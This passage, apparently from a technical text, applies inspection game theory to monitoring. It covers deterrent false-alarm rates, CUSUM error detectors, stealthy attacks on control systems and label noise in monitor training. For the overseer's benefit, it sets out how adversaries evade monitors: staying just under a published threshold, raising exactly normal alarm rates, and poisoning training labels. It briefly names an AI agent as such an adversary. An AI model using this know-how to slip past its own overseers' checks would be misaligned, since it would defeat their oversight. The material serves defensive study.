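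The company has its own sum to do. A check costs 1.50 euros and brings in 60 euros if the passenger has no ticket, so it pays for itself if at least 2.5% of passengers are evading the fare. If everyone paid, the company would save money by dropping the checks, and passengers would then stop paying. If nobody paid, the company would check everyone, and passengers would start paying again. The situation is stable only when neither side can do better by changing its own conduct, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Here that means checking 5% of passengers while 2.5% evade. In general, the audit rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the evasion rate is the cost of a check divided by the fine:

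| Fare | Fine | Cost of a check | Passengers checked | Passengers evading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 euros | 60 euros | 1.50 euros | 5% | 2.5% |
| 6 euros | 60 euros | 1.50 euros | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 euros | 120 euros | 1.50 euros | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 3 euros | 60 euros | 0.75 euros | 5% | 1.25% |

Doubling the fare makes evasion more tempting, but the company responds by checking twice as often, so the evasion rate stays the same. Halving the cost of a check halves evasion, even though nothing changes for the passengers. The 2.5% evasion rate therefore depends on the payoffs, including the company's own, unlike a natural error rate such as the share of tickets a machine misprints. If the company cut its checks from 5% to 4% because evasion had stayed at 2.5% for years, every passenger in the model would stop paying. Real passengers differ in honesty, so the change would be more gradual. Avenhaus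 adds that passengers who have a monthly ticket but forget to carry it don't change the results much.

Munich's audit rate was close to the fare divided by the fine. Under the model, fines should have paid for the checks at that rate, but they covered only half the cost. Avenhaus suggests that the checks weren't truly random, because habitual evaders often recognized the inspectors in time, and that passengers vary in how often and when they travel. Nobody could tell from the treasurer's accounts whether few people were evading fares or whether the evaders were avoiding the inspectors.

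### Committing to the checks

In the ticket game, 2.5% of passengers evade because the company would drop its checks if everyone paid. If the company could commit to keep checking, it could end evasion. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyzes this kind of commitment, in which the inspector announces an inspection probability and the other side then chooses its best response. The inspector commits to the same probability it would use without commitment, but the other side now always obeys the rules.

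The theory treats a 5% chance of a check as enough to deter evasion, although a passenger facing exactly 5% has no reason to prefer paying. It does so because the company can always raise the rate very slightly. At 5.1%, evasion costs 3.06 euros on average, and paying is cheaper.

At 5.1% the company spends about 7.7 cents per passenger on checks and collects no fines, which leaves it 2.9235 euros per passenger, compared with 2.925 euros without the commitment. Ending evasion therefore costs it 0.15 cents per passenger, with no financial gain, because it valued money from fines as much as money from fares. The department from the earlier examples would benefit much more, since it loses far more from a bad invoice than it could recover from the sender.

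An adversary can't make a similar announcement, because it can't openly declare that it will break the rules. Avenhaus and colleagues conclude that the inspector is the natural leader. However, the adversary must be able to believe the inspector's announcement. *Recursive Inspection Games* gives the hypothetical example of an inspector using a roulette wheel whose probabilities anyone can verify.

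In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study an overseer that wants another party to obey a rule and report its own lapses. In the best arrangement they find, the overseer inspects at predictable intervals and suspends inspections while the other party is paying fines for a lapse it has reported. The overseer would do better if it could commit to random inspections, because these make honesty easier to sustain.

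A commitment to run checks is hardest to keep when it works, because checks that deter everyone find nothing, and a manager who wants to save money will see them as waste. Likewise, an overseer who raises the alarm threshold whenever staff complain about false alarms has not committed to it, and an adversary can wait until complaints have led to a higher threshold before acting.

### The false alarm rate that deters

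Ticket inspectors rarely mistake a valid ticket for an invalid one, but most monitors raise false alarms, and these are unpleasant for honest people too. Avenhaus includes this cost in a second model, about arms control. Let R be what the adversary gains from an undetected violation, F the penalty for a detected one, and C what a false alarm costs someone who has done nothing wrong. On average, an honest party loses C times the false alarm rate. A violator gains R times the miss rate and loses F times the detection probability. Honesty is the better choice if

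miss rate < (F − C × false alarm rate) / (F + R).

Suppose that honest items have normally distributed scores and that a chosen error raises the score by two standard deviations. Let the penalty be 1, the gain 4 and the cost of a false alarm 0.1. The miss rate then has to be just under 20%. The threshold determines both the false alarm rate and the miss rate:

| False alarm rate | Miss rate | Average result of a violation | Average result of honesty |
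|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | +2.14 | −0.001 |
| 5% | 36% | +0.81 | −0.005 |
| 10% | 24% | +0.18 | −0.010 |
| 13% | 19% | −0.04 | −0.013 |

The adversary is indifferent between complying and violating at a false alarm rate of about 12.5%, and does better by complying at any higher rate. At the customary rates of 1% and 5%, it still does better by violating. Avenhaus and Krieger argue that an inspector shouldn't simply adopt a conventional rate, as researchers do in medicine and biology, because false alarms in nuclear safeguards can have serious consequences for both sides. They consider it more natural to choose the rate that best serves the inspector's aims.

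For the department, a rate of 12.5% would mean about 1,250 false alarms among 10,000 items, compared with 100 at a rate of 1%. It may not be able to afford that. But the rate it needs depends heavily on how strongly errors stand out and on how the gain compares with the penalty. The next table gives the lowest false alarm rate that deters, with the penalty still at 1 and the cost of a false alarm at 0.1:

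| Gain from an undetected violation | Errors raise the score by 1 standard deviation | By 2 | By 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 45% | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 62% | 24% | 4.3% |

A better monitor that made errors stand out by three standard deviations would cut the department's false alarms from 1,250 to about 150. The overseer could also raise the penalty or reduce what an adversary can gain from one error.

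The figures above assume the adversary needs only one error. Suppose instead that the adversary needs 20, R is the gain from all 20 together, and the overseer imposes the penalty after detecting any one of them. With errors that stand out by two standard deviations and a false alarm rate of 1%, the chance that the monitor misses all 20 is about 1 in 11,000. The department could raise the threshold until there were only about three false alarms a month, and the adversary still wouldn't expect to gain from a violation. Both results hold only if the monitor misses each error independently. If it catches either all 20 or none, the overseer needs the same threshold as for a single error.

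### Why the overseer should announce the threshold

Avenhaus first considers an inspector who makes no announcement and decides each time whether to run a test with a fixed false alarm rate. The other side can't be honest all the time in equilibrium. If it were, the test could only produce false alarms, so the inspector would stop running it, and violations would become safe.

When the test is good enough to deter, both sides therefore mix their strategies, as in the ticket game. How often the violator breaks the rules depends on the inspector's payoffs. Suppose the test has a 13% false alarm rate and a 19% miss rate, and the inspector gains ten times as much from detecting a violation as it loses from a false alarm. The violator then breaks the rules about 1.6% of the time. Doubling the inspector's loss from a false alarm nearly doubles that rate.

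In Avenhaus's alternative, the inspector always runs the test, chooses the false alarm rate and announces it in a way that the other side believes. The inspector's best choice is the lowest rate that deters all violations. In the example, violations fall from 1.6% to zero. The inspector still has to investigate the false alarms.

This makes no sense to an overseer who judges a test by what it finds. Avenhaus reports a related complaint from arms control officials, who ask why analysts keep assuming that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. He answers that nobody can show that honesty is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating.

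Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, note that various international safeguards systems already tell the inspected party about the test in advance. They also allow for an adversary who adapts the violation to the test, for example by dividing a theft of nuclear material into portions of different sizes. When the payoffs don't depend on the timing or the division, the inspector can find the right test in two steps:

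1. For each false alarm rate, find the test with the lowest miss rate against the division that suits the adversary best.
2. Use that miss rate in the deterrence formula, and choose the false alarm rate at which the adversary is indifferent.

If a monitor's threshold is published, an adversary who can calculate an invoice's score before submitting it can adjust the invoice until it falls just below the threshold. The miss rate is then 100%, and announcing the threshold has only helped the adversary. To deter violations, the overseer needs to announce the false alarm rate and the penalty, but it can keep the scoring method secret. It should still assume that the adversary knows something about the method when estimating the miss rate.

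An announcement doesn't always deter violations. Avenhaus and Krieger study a plant that might face one interim inspection during the year, with a thorough check at the end. They find that, depending on the payoffs, any sufficiently high false alarm rate may deter the operator, or only rates in a middle range, or none at all. Frequent false alarms also penalize honest operators, and an operator who expects to be accused either way has less reason to obey.

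The simpler formula shows the same effect if a false alarm harms a supplier more than the penalty for cheating does. For example, a supplier caught with a false invoice might only have to correct it, while an alarm on an honest invoice holds up payment for weeks. If the false alarm harms the supplier three times as much as the penalty, no threshold would deter cheating in the example with two standard deviations. Clearing honest suppliers quickly would then deter cheating more than changing the threshold.

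### What an AI audit tool changes

A better monitor may also lead the overseer to do less work. *Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process* (Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger, 2025) models a company manager who may commit fraud and an auditor who decides how hard to look for it. The company's internal controls are either strong, which makes fraud harder for the manager, or weak. An AI tool checks the accounts for anomalies and classifies the controls as strong or weak, sometimes wrongly. The auditor sees this classification before deciding how much work to do.

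They prove that the tool reduces both fraud and the auditor's average effort but does not change the overall probability that a company commits fraud and escapes detection. The figures below come from putting illustrative values into their formulas. Half of the companies have strong controls, and the tool classifies 80% of each kind correctly. The manager's gain from a successful fraud equals the penalty, and strong controls add a cost of half that amount.

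| Per 1,000 audits | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds committed | 20 | 18 |
| Frauds caught | 10 | 8 |
| Frauds missed | 10 | 10 |
| Auditor's average effort (without the tool = 100) | 100 | 76 |

The number of missed frauds stays at 10 because the auditor stops when another hour of work would cost more than it would save. Each hour uncovers a fixed proportion of the frauds still hidden, so an hour becomes less useful as fewer remain. The number still hidden when the auditor stops depends on the cost of the auditor's time, how effective the work is and how much a missed fraud would damage the auditor's reputation, and the tool changes none of these. A heavier penalty for managers doesn't change the number of missed frauds either, because it reduces fraud but the auditor then works less.

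In this model, the tool also lowers the share of managers with weak controls who commit fraud from 4% to 2.8%, but raises it from zero to 0.8% among those with strong controls. The auditor works harder at companies that the tool classifies as weak and does much less at the others, so fraud becomes worthwhile for some managers with strong controls.

The paper's abstract says that the probability of detecting an actual fraud stays the same, but its introduction says that a larger share of actual frauds goes undetected. The propositions support the introduction. If fewer frauds occur and the same number escape detection, the auditor catches a smaller share of them. In the example, that share falls from 50% to 44%.

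An audit firm that counted only the frauds it caught would see a fall from 10 to 8, but couldn't tell whether the tool was deterring fraud or missing it. There could have been 18 frauds, of which 10 escaped, or still 20, of which 12 escaped. A monitor catches nothing whether it deters every violation or misses every one. To tell the difference, the overseer needs an independent estimate of how many errors remain in the work it has passed.

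As in the ticket game, part of the problem is that the overseer puts in less effort when violations become rarer. In the version without the tool, if the auditor had to work slightly harder than in equilibrium, fraud would be unprofitable for every manager. A regulator could try to require this if it could measure how hard auditors work.

Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger also let the auditor choose the tool's alarm threshold, the number of anomalies at which it rates a company's controls as weak. A low threshold flags every company with weak controls but also some with strong ones. In their numerical example, the low threshold leads to slightly less fraud (33.9% of companies instead of 34.0%), but the auditor prefers the high one because it requires less work. The difference in fraud is tiny, but whoever does the investigating may not choose the threshold that prevents the most fraud.

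The model assumes that the company can't manipulate its data to make weak controls look strong, and that the tool's training data has no problems. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out these possibilities, which would matter in practice. An adversary who could fool the tool would know which companies the auditor was likely to neglect.

### Thresholds that limit the damage

The overseer cannot punish some adversaries, such as a hacker in another country. It can then choose the threshold that minimizes its own losses, assuming the adversary will attack in the most damaging way. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, calculate such thresholds for a city's water network. The attacker falsifies readings from pressure sensors until the monitor detects the attack. The false readings can hide leaks and burst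 pipes, and the damage each hour is proportional to the demand for water.

A low threshold detects attacks quickly but raises many false alarms. In one example, detecting attacks immediately gives a false alarm rate of 95%, while allowing a 23-hour delay lowers it to 2%. The overseer's loss is the cost of investigating the day's false alarms plus the damage done before detection. The attacker knows the threshold and starts at the hour that is worst for the overseer. For each possible delay, the overseer computes the loss from an attack at the worst hour, then sets the threshold to give the delay with the lowest loss.

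If each false alarm adds 8 units of loss, the best fixed threshold detects an attack after six hours. The attacker starts in hour 9 and does 99 units of damage. The total loss is 181.86 units, and the rest comes from false alarms, which implies a false alarm rate of about 43%. An overseer who started from the customary 1% would not have considered this threshold, but attacks here do enough damage to justify the false alarms. If each false alarm adds 7 units instead, the best delay falls to five hours.

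A fixed threshold raises as many false alarms when little water is flowing as when demand is high. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore let the threshold change during the day, with each change adding 10 units to the total loss. The best schedule allows a detection delay of 23 hours until hour 11, then one hour until hour 15, and three hours for most of the rest of the day. Under this schedule, the most damaging attack starts in hour 13 and does 39 units of damage, compared with 99 under the fixed threshold. False alarms and threshold changes together add about 100 units, compared with 83 for false alarms under the fixed threshold, but the total loss falls by 24%, to 138.88. If each change adds 45 units or more, a fixed threshold is best.

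The overseer sets this schedule in advance from the damage an attack could do at each hour, so the attacker can't shift it as they could a threshold recalculated from recent data. The department could similarly lower its threshold for large invoices, in line with the harm-weighted rule for audits.

The schedule relies on the assumption that an attack continues until the monitor detects it. An attacker who starts early in the morning will normally still be active in hour 12, when the threshold drops. One who stops before then may escape detection and can return the next morning. The model covers a single attack on a single day, so it doesn't count the damage from repeated attacks.

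### When the payoffs are unknown

To use the deterrence formula, the overseer must know what the adversary gains from a violation and how much the adversary minds the penalty. Avenhaus and Krieger write that nobody has yet put their method for choosing a false alarm rate into practice, because it depends so heavily on both sides' payoffs.

As with the harm-weighted rule, underestimating the adversary's gain is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose the overseer thinks a violation is worth 1 to the adversary and sets a false alarm rate of 2.3%, which would be enough to deter violations if that estimate were right. If a violation is really worth 4, the adversary gains about 1.5 on average from each attempt.

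There may also be several adversaries with different motives. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that, for one state, a high enough detection probability can substitute for the payoffs, but that no single figure is right for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said that officials who wanted a single figure anyway were seeking "a technical solution of a political problem". An overseer who has to treat everyone alike can set the threshold for the adversary with the most to gain relative to the penalty, but this causes more false alarms for the others.

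Some inspection plans can be set without knowing the payoffs. In an example from Avenhaus and Krieger, a plant undergoes a thorough check at the end of the year and one surprise inspection at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The operator gains more the longer a violation goes undetected. If the inspector chooses the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, a violation lasts at most 1.83 quarters on average, whenever the operator starts it. The operator will obey if the penalty exceeds 1.83 times the gain per quarter. The inspector doesn't need to know whether it does, because the same plan deters violations if the penalty is large enough and is the best plan against an operator who violates. This works because the inspections in the example raise no false alarms. If they did, the best plan would depend on the payoffs.

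If the adversary doesn't care about penalties, F is zero and no miss rate satisfies the deterrence formula. This could be true of a hacker beyond the reach of the law, or of an AI agent. The threshold still limits what such an adversary gets from each attempt, provided that the overseer can stop or reverse the errors it detects. With a gain of 4, an attempt brings in 2.5 on average at a false alarm rate of 1%, and less than 0.8 at 13%. The overseer can then choose the threshold as Ghafouri and colleagues do, by comparing the damage from the worst attack with the cost of the false alarms.

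## Detecting small errors that add up over time

An adversary who adds 15 errors a month to the department's usual 100 has about a 7% chance each month of setting off the count alarm at 130. On average the alarm takes 14 months to go off, and by then the adversary has added about 200 errors. The alarm is slow because it uses only the current month's count. A month with 115 errors is not unusual, but a year of such months would almost never happen by chance, and a test that combines counts across months can detect it.

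### Running totals

The simplest test that takes earlier months into account adds up the errors over a year. In a year of honest work the department expects 1,200 errors. The standard deviation of that total is about 34, much less than twelve times the monthly standard deviation of 10, because good and bad months partly cancel out. An alarm set three standard deviations above the mean goes off at 1,304 errors. With 15 extra errors a month, the total averages 1,380 and the alarm goes off about 99% of the time.

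The extra errors grow in proportion to the number of months, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number, as it did with the number of items in a single month. After one month the adversary has added 15 errors, and three standard deviations are 30. After four months both figures are about 60. After nine months the adversary has added 135 errors, and three standard deviations are 90.

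A running total has two weaknesses. If the overseer checks it only once a year, the adversary can make 180 errors before anyone notices. And if the first months happen to have 40 fewer errors than expected, an adversary who starts later can make 40 errors before the total rises above normal.

### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids both problems. Each month the overseer subtracts the expected number of errors and a fixed allowance from the actual number, then adds the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, the overseer resets it to zero so that a surplus from good months can't offset later errors. An alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a threshold.

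Suppose the department sets the allowance at 5 and the threshold at 44. In the table below, the first two months have no manipulation, and an adversary raises the average to 115 from the third month on.

| Month | Errors | Errors minus 105 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | +4 | 4 |
| 2 | 94 | −11 | 0 |
| 3 | 112 | +7 | 7 |
| 4 | 121 | +16 | 23 |
| 5 | 108 | +3 | 26 |
| 6 | 119 | +14 | 40 |
| 7 | 115 | +10 | 50 |

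The alarm goes off in month 7, although no month came near 130 errors. By a standard approximation, this CUSUM raises a false alarm roughly once in 40 years, about as rarely as the monthly alarm. The CUSUM takes about five months on average to detect 15 extra errors a month, so the adversary makes about 75 errors instead of 200.

The CUSUM is worse at catching a single bad month. If it starts from zero, it takes 150 errors in a single month to set it off that month. The department can run both alarms together, with a false alarm about every 20 years at worst.

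The monthly alarm is an extreme case of CUSUM, with an allowance of 29 and a threshold of zero. Up to 29 extra errors in a month don't trigger it, and they don't count toward later months.

### Nuclear material accountancy

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem when a state might take material in many small portions. At the end of each inventory period, they subtract the measured stock from the stock recorded in the plant's books (the opening stock plus what came in, minus what went out) and call the difference "material unaccounted for".

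Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, treat a series of such periods as a game. In their first version, timing doesn't matter. The plant's operator decides at the start whether to divert a fixed goal amount and how to divide it among the n periods. The operator gains nothing by diverting less than the goal amount and nothing extra by diverting more. The inspector sees all n differences before deciding whether to raise an alarm.

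Avenhaus and Okada first find the best test for a given false alarm rate, then use the payoffs to determine that rate and how often the operator diverts.

The best test adds up the n differences and raises an alarm if the sum is too large. If the inspector gave one period less weight than the others, the operator could take more in that period. With equal weights, the sum rises by the whole goal amount however the operator divides it. The operator also has a division against which no other test does better than the sum. It takes more in periods whose measured difference tends to move with the total, which for two equally uncertain periods means half in each. Neither side can then improve on its choice. For a goal amount M, the detection probability is

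Φ(M/σ − z),

where σ is the standard deviation of the sum, z is the multiplier that gives the chosen false alarm rate, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Adding up the monthly differences also cancels some of the measurement error. If the inspectors overstate the stock at the end of January, January's difference comes out too small and February's too large by the same amount, so the error disappears from the total. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 kilogram for each stock measurement and 0.5 kilograms for each month's flows. The standard deviation of the difference is then 1.5 kilograms for one month and 2.2 kilograms for the whole year. The yearly figure would be 5.2 kilograms if the errors in the intermediate stocks did not cancel. With a 5% false alarm rate for the year, a test on the sum has a 97% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium. Twelve separate monthly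 tests with the same overall false alarm rate would have about a 16% chance of detecting it if the operator took equal amounts each month.

The best test therefore ignores the stocks measured during the year. Avenhaus and Zamir also studied a two-period version in which the inspector may raise an alarm after the first period. As long as timing doesn't matter, the inspector still waits and tests the sum.

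### When early detection matters

Waiting is harder to justify if harm begins with the first portion. In the department, each bad invoice costs money as soon as somebody pays it. Avenhaus and Zamir therefore added a loss for the inspector if material is missing in the first period. They also allowed the operator to abandon the diversion if the first difference looked suspiciously high. The equations were then too complicated to solve exactly, so they calculated examples for two periods. In the examples below, the penalty for a detected diversion is twice the operator's gain from an undetected one.

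| | Low cost of delay | High cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold in the first period, in goal amounts | 3.28 | 1.72 |
| Share of the material taken in the first period | 50% | 32% |
| False alarm rate over both periods | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| Miss rate over both periods | 61% | 60% |

The inspector now uses a real alarm in the first period, and the operator responds by taking more in the second. The miss rate hardly changes, though there are more false alarms. The miss rate is high in both cases because the figures imply a measurement error about as large as the goal amount. In these solutions, the operator either obeys the rules in both periods or carries on until there is an alarm, so it never uses the option to stop.

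An overseer can also detect violations sooner by making interim inspections during the year. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish between judging such a plan by how long a violation lasts before it is detected and judging it by whether the violation is detected before a critical deadline. Rothenstein and Zamir use the first criterion in their model of the polluting plant. The inspector has one unannounced interim inspection, and the operator doesn't know when it has taken place unless it raises an alarm.

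If the operator knows the inspection date, the best date for a perfect inspection is the middle of the year. The operator can start on the first day or just after the inspection, and the violation lasts six months either way. A random date does better. In the best plan for a perfect inspection, the inspector never comes after about 63% of the year has passed, and earlier dates are somewhat less likely than later ones. A violation then lasts at most 1/e of a year on average, or 4.4 months. The results change as follows if the inspection has a 5% false alarm rate and misses 20% of violations:

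| Longest average violation | Perfect inspection | Imperfect inspection |
|---|---|---|
| No interim inspection | 12 months | 12 months |
| Best known date | 6 months | 6.7 months |
| Best random date | 4.4 months | 5.4 months |

Nearly all of the extra month in the last row comes from the misses. False alarms add a little, because after one the operator knows that the only interim inspection is over and it is safe to start a violation. With no misses, a 5% false alarm rate would lengthen the average violation by only about a day or two.

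The model assumes that an inspection can find a violation that started months earlier, but some violations leave no trace. *Recursive Inspection Games* covers a series of thefts that an inspector can detect only in the period when they happen. The inspector has a limited number of inspections, and the other side sees each one. Suppose there are three inspections for twelve months, and the penalty for a detected theft equals the gain from an undetected one. The inspector should inspect in the first month with a probability of 22%. The probability for the second month falls to 16% if the inspector used an inspection in the first month and rises to 24% if not.

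These probabilities don't depend on how many thefts the other side is planning or how much each theft is worth, as long as the penalty is proportional to the gain. The inspector can therefore follow the plan without knowing whether anyone stole anything in months without an inspection.

### Comparing detectors by the harm they allow

Overseers usually choose a detector by its detection rate on a set of test cases. This rate is a poor guide to how the detector will perform against an adversary who adapts to each threshold. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, point out that every detector has a detection rate of zero against an adversary who always stays below its threshold. They propose measuring how much harm such an adversary can do per unit of time. If two detectors have the same average time between false alarms,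 the better one allows less harm.

They prefer the average time between false alarms to a false alarm rate because the number of false alarms a rate produces depends on how often the detector makes a decision. A rate of 0.1% means one false alarm in about 80 years for a test that runs monthly, and more than one a day for a test that runs every minute. A test with a memory may also wait for more evidence before deciding, so its decisions don't come at regular intervals. Staff can more easily judge whether they can cope with one false alarm a week than with a rate of 0.1%.

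*Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) argues that the number of separate false alarms usually matters more than the number of moments wrongly flagged. It also treats further alarms about something already detected as unnecessary and warns that they can weaken users' trust. If the department's CUSUM stays above 44 for three months while staff investigate, the overseer should count that as one alarm.

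Operators often set the threshold as low as an acceptable false alarm rate allows, according to *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021). The harm measure then helps them choose between types of detector. Urbina and colleagues found that most earlier work on control systems used tests without memory, and that tests with memory limited harm better. In a water treatment plant built for experiments, a CUSUM with nearly three hours between false alarms kept a tank from overflowing. A test without memory could prevent the overflow only with very frequent false alarms.

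How much harm an adversary can do depends on which condition it has to meet. Under the zero-alarm condition, it never raises an alarm. Under the hidden condition, it raises alarms exactly as often as honest work does. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks*, note that zero-alarm conduct can be detected because the usual false alarms stop. If an alarm normally goes off once in 40 years, the department would learn nothing from its not going off. But if a monitor that normally raises 100 false alarms a month raised none, the overseer should find out why.

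The hidden condition allows more harm. In *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017) show that the condition puts no upper limit on the harm, because it fixes how often a score may exceed the threshold but not by how much. They obtain a limit only by leaving out the rare large scores. An overseer can do something similar by recording the size of every alarm and investigating the largest first, or by stopping work automatically when a score exceeds a second, much higher threshold.

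### The chi-squared detector and the CUSUM

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compared two detectors under the zero-alarm condition. Both compute a score by squaring the gap between a machine's sensor readings and a model's predictions of them, then scaling it by the usual noise. The chi-squared detector raises an alarm if a single score exceeds its threshold. The CUSUM detector adds up the scores, subtracting an allowance each time.

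An adversary who raises no alarm can hold the score at the chi-squared threshold forever. With a CUSUM, the long-run average score can't exceed the allowance, because anything above it would build up until the alarm went off. The CUSUM's own threshold permits only a limited extra deviation, whose effect dies away in the stable systems they study. Because the score is a squared distance, the largest lasting harm is proportional to its square root. The limit on harm is therefore higher with the chi-squared detector by a factor of

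√(chi-squared threshold / CUSUM allowance).

In a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors and a false alarm rate of 2%, the chi-squared threshold was 9.83 and the allowance was 6. At these settings, the chi-squared detector allows up to 28% more harm.

The paper also says that, with two sensors and false alarm rates from 1% to 10%, the chi-squared detector's limit is at least twice as high as the CUSUM's. But its formula takes the square root of the threshold (4.6 to 9.2) divided by the allowance (close to 2), which gives a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. The factor is above two throughout that range only if the square root is left out. The two detectors would be equally good at a false alarm rate of 37%, not 63% as the paper says. The CUSUM is still better at any practical rate, but by less than the paper claims.

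The allowance has to be larger than the average score of honest work, or the sum will keep climbing until it causes a false alarm. In the reactor, that average is 3. An allowance 5% above it would raise the factor from 1.28 to about 1.77, but the CUSUM's threshold would have to rise from 4.1 to 12.3 to keep the false alarm rate at 2%. A lower allowance limits lasting harm more tightly, but the higher threshold it requires lets the adversary do more harm at the start.

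### False alarms from repeated tests

Every additional test adds a chance of a false alarm. A monthly test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise at least one false alarm in 46% of honest years. The department's CUSUM raises one in fewer than 3% of years, but only because its threshold is set to allow for repeated testing. If the department ran a separate CUSUM for each of 50 clerks, each with one false alarm in about 40 years, it would have a false alarm about every nine months.

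Varying the threshold can ease the conflict between avoiding false alarms and limiting harm. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) suggests choosing the average time between false alarms at random for each period. The threshold then keeps false alarms rare in some periods and limits what an undetected adversary can do in others. This works only if the adversary can't tell which kind of period is under way, so an overseer who wants to announce a threshold as a deterrent would have to announce the probabilities instead.

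### Choosing the allowance from tolerable harm

The department's errors don't fade like a disturbance in a stable reactor. Each one is a further loss, so the overseer needs a limit on their total. Let a be the CUSUM's allowance and h its threshold. Each month the sum rises by at least the number of errors minus 100 minus a. If it is still no higher than h after n months, there can't have been more than n(100 + a) + h errors altogether. Honest errors account for 100n of these on average, which leaves the adversary at most

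na + h

errors. This holds even if the adversary can see the honest count and the CUSUM before adding errors. It assumes that the adversary adds to the honest errors and doesn't replace them.

Suppose the company can tolerate a loss of $1,000,000 a year from chosen errors. The manager's check limits each error to $10,000, so the department can tolerate 100 errors a year. The table compares several allowances. Each approximate threshold gives one false alarm in about 40 years.

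| Allowance (a) | Threshold (h) | Most chosen errors in one year | In five years | Average wait to detect 15 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 106 | 202 | 7 months |
| 4 | 52 | 100 | 292 | 5 months |
| 5 | 44 | 104 | 344 | 5 months |
| 10 | 24 | 144 | 624 | 5 months |
| 29 (the monthly alarm) | 0 | 348 | 1,740 | 14 months |

An allowance of 4 just meets the target. A smaller allowance requires a higher threshold, so it brings no benefit over one year. It helps over five years, because the adversary can use up the threshold only once but can use the allowance every month.

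If the company could tolerate only 80 errors a year, the department would have to accept more false alarms. If it accepted about one every ten years, an allowance of 3 and a threshold of 43 would limit the adversary to 79 errors in the first year. An alarm on the annual total, with the same chance of a false alarm in a year as the CUSUMs in the table, would limit the adversary to about 67. This lower limit fits Avenhaus and Zamir's result that the plain sum is best when timing doesn't matter. But the alarm would come only at the end of the year.

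A small allowance also requires a very accurate estimate of the natural error rate. If the department estimates 100 errors a month but honest work produces 103, the CUSUM with an allowance of 5 will raise a false alarm about every six years instead of every 40. At 105, it will raise one about every two and a half years. To know the monthly average to within 5 errors, with 95% confidence, the department has to redo about 15 months of work, or 150,000 items. To know it to within 2 errors, the department has to redo about eight years of work, and the natural rate will probably have changed during that time. A department with less data on honest work than that should use a larger allowance and rely more on audits to limit the harm.

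## Protecting the labels that train and grade a monitor

The count alarm relies on a monthly check that can tell wrong items from right ones. A monitor that scores each item has to learn the difference, usually from past items that people or other programs have labeled good or bad. The overseer then grades the monitor on more labeled items. Some of these labels will be wrong, which is called label noise. In training, wrong labels can teach the monitor to pass bad items, and in grading they can hide that it does. Wrong training labels change the monitor's scores, whereas contaminated calibration data moves only the threshold.

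Suppose the department's clerks have labeled 10,000 past invoices, and the department has 1,000 candidate monitors, such as one program with different settings. It picks the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels. A candidate's observed error is the share of labels it disagrees with. Its true error is the share of items it judges wrongly, which the department can't see directly.

Computer scientists study such choices with a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner's goal is to find, with high probability, a rule whose true error is below a small target e, whatever mix of items it faces (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*).

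### Five kinds of label noise

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys what happens when some examples are wrong. The main models differ in who picks the wrong examples and what can happen to them. In this table, h is the noise rate (below one half), and each model includes the one above it as a special case.

| Model | Which examples can go wrong | What happens to them |
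|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Each with the same probability h | The label flips |
| Massart noise | Each with its own probability, at most h | The label flips |
| Malicious label noise | Each with probability h | The adversary decides whether to flip the label |
| Malicious noise | Each with probability h | The adversary can replace the item and its label |
| Nasty noise | A share h, which the adversary picks after seeing all the examples | The adversary can replace the item and its label |

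A clerk who occasionally clicks the wrong button produces random noise. Clerks who make more mistakes on complicated invoices produce Massart noise. A dishonest clerk who receives a random 5% of the invoices to label can cause malicious label noise at a rate of 5%. If the clerk can also replace those invoices with invented ones, they can cause malicious noise. Someone who can open the finished file and change any 500 of its 10,000 entries can cause nasty noise.

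### Why random errors do little harm

Suppose each label flips with probability h and a candidate has a true error of t. The candidate disagrees with a label if the label is right and the candidate is wrong, which has probability (1 − h)t, or if the label is wrong and the candidate is right, which has probability h(1 − t). Adding the two gives

observed error = h + (1 − 2h)t.

With a noise rate of 20%, the candidates look like this:

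| True error | Observed error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |

All the good candidates look much worse than they are, but they stay in the same order. With enough labels, the department will still pick the right one.

It needs more labels than it would without noise, because the differences between candidates shrink by a factor of 1 − 2h. To measure a difference half as large, the department needs four times as many examples, so the number it needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2h)². That multiplies the number by 2.8 at a noise rate of 20%, by 25 at 40% and by 100 at 45%. The full formula, which Diochnos takes from work by Angluin and Laird, says that

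2 ln(2N/δ) / (e²(1 − 2h)²)

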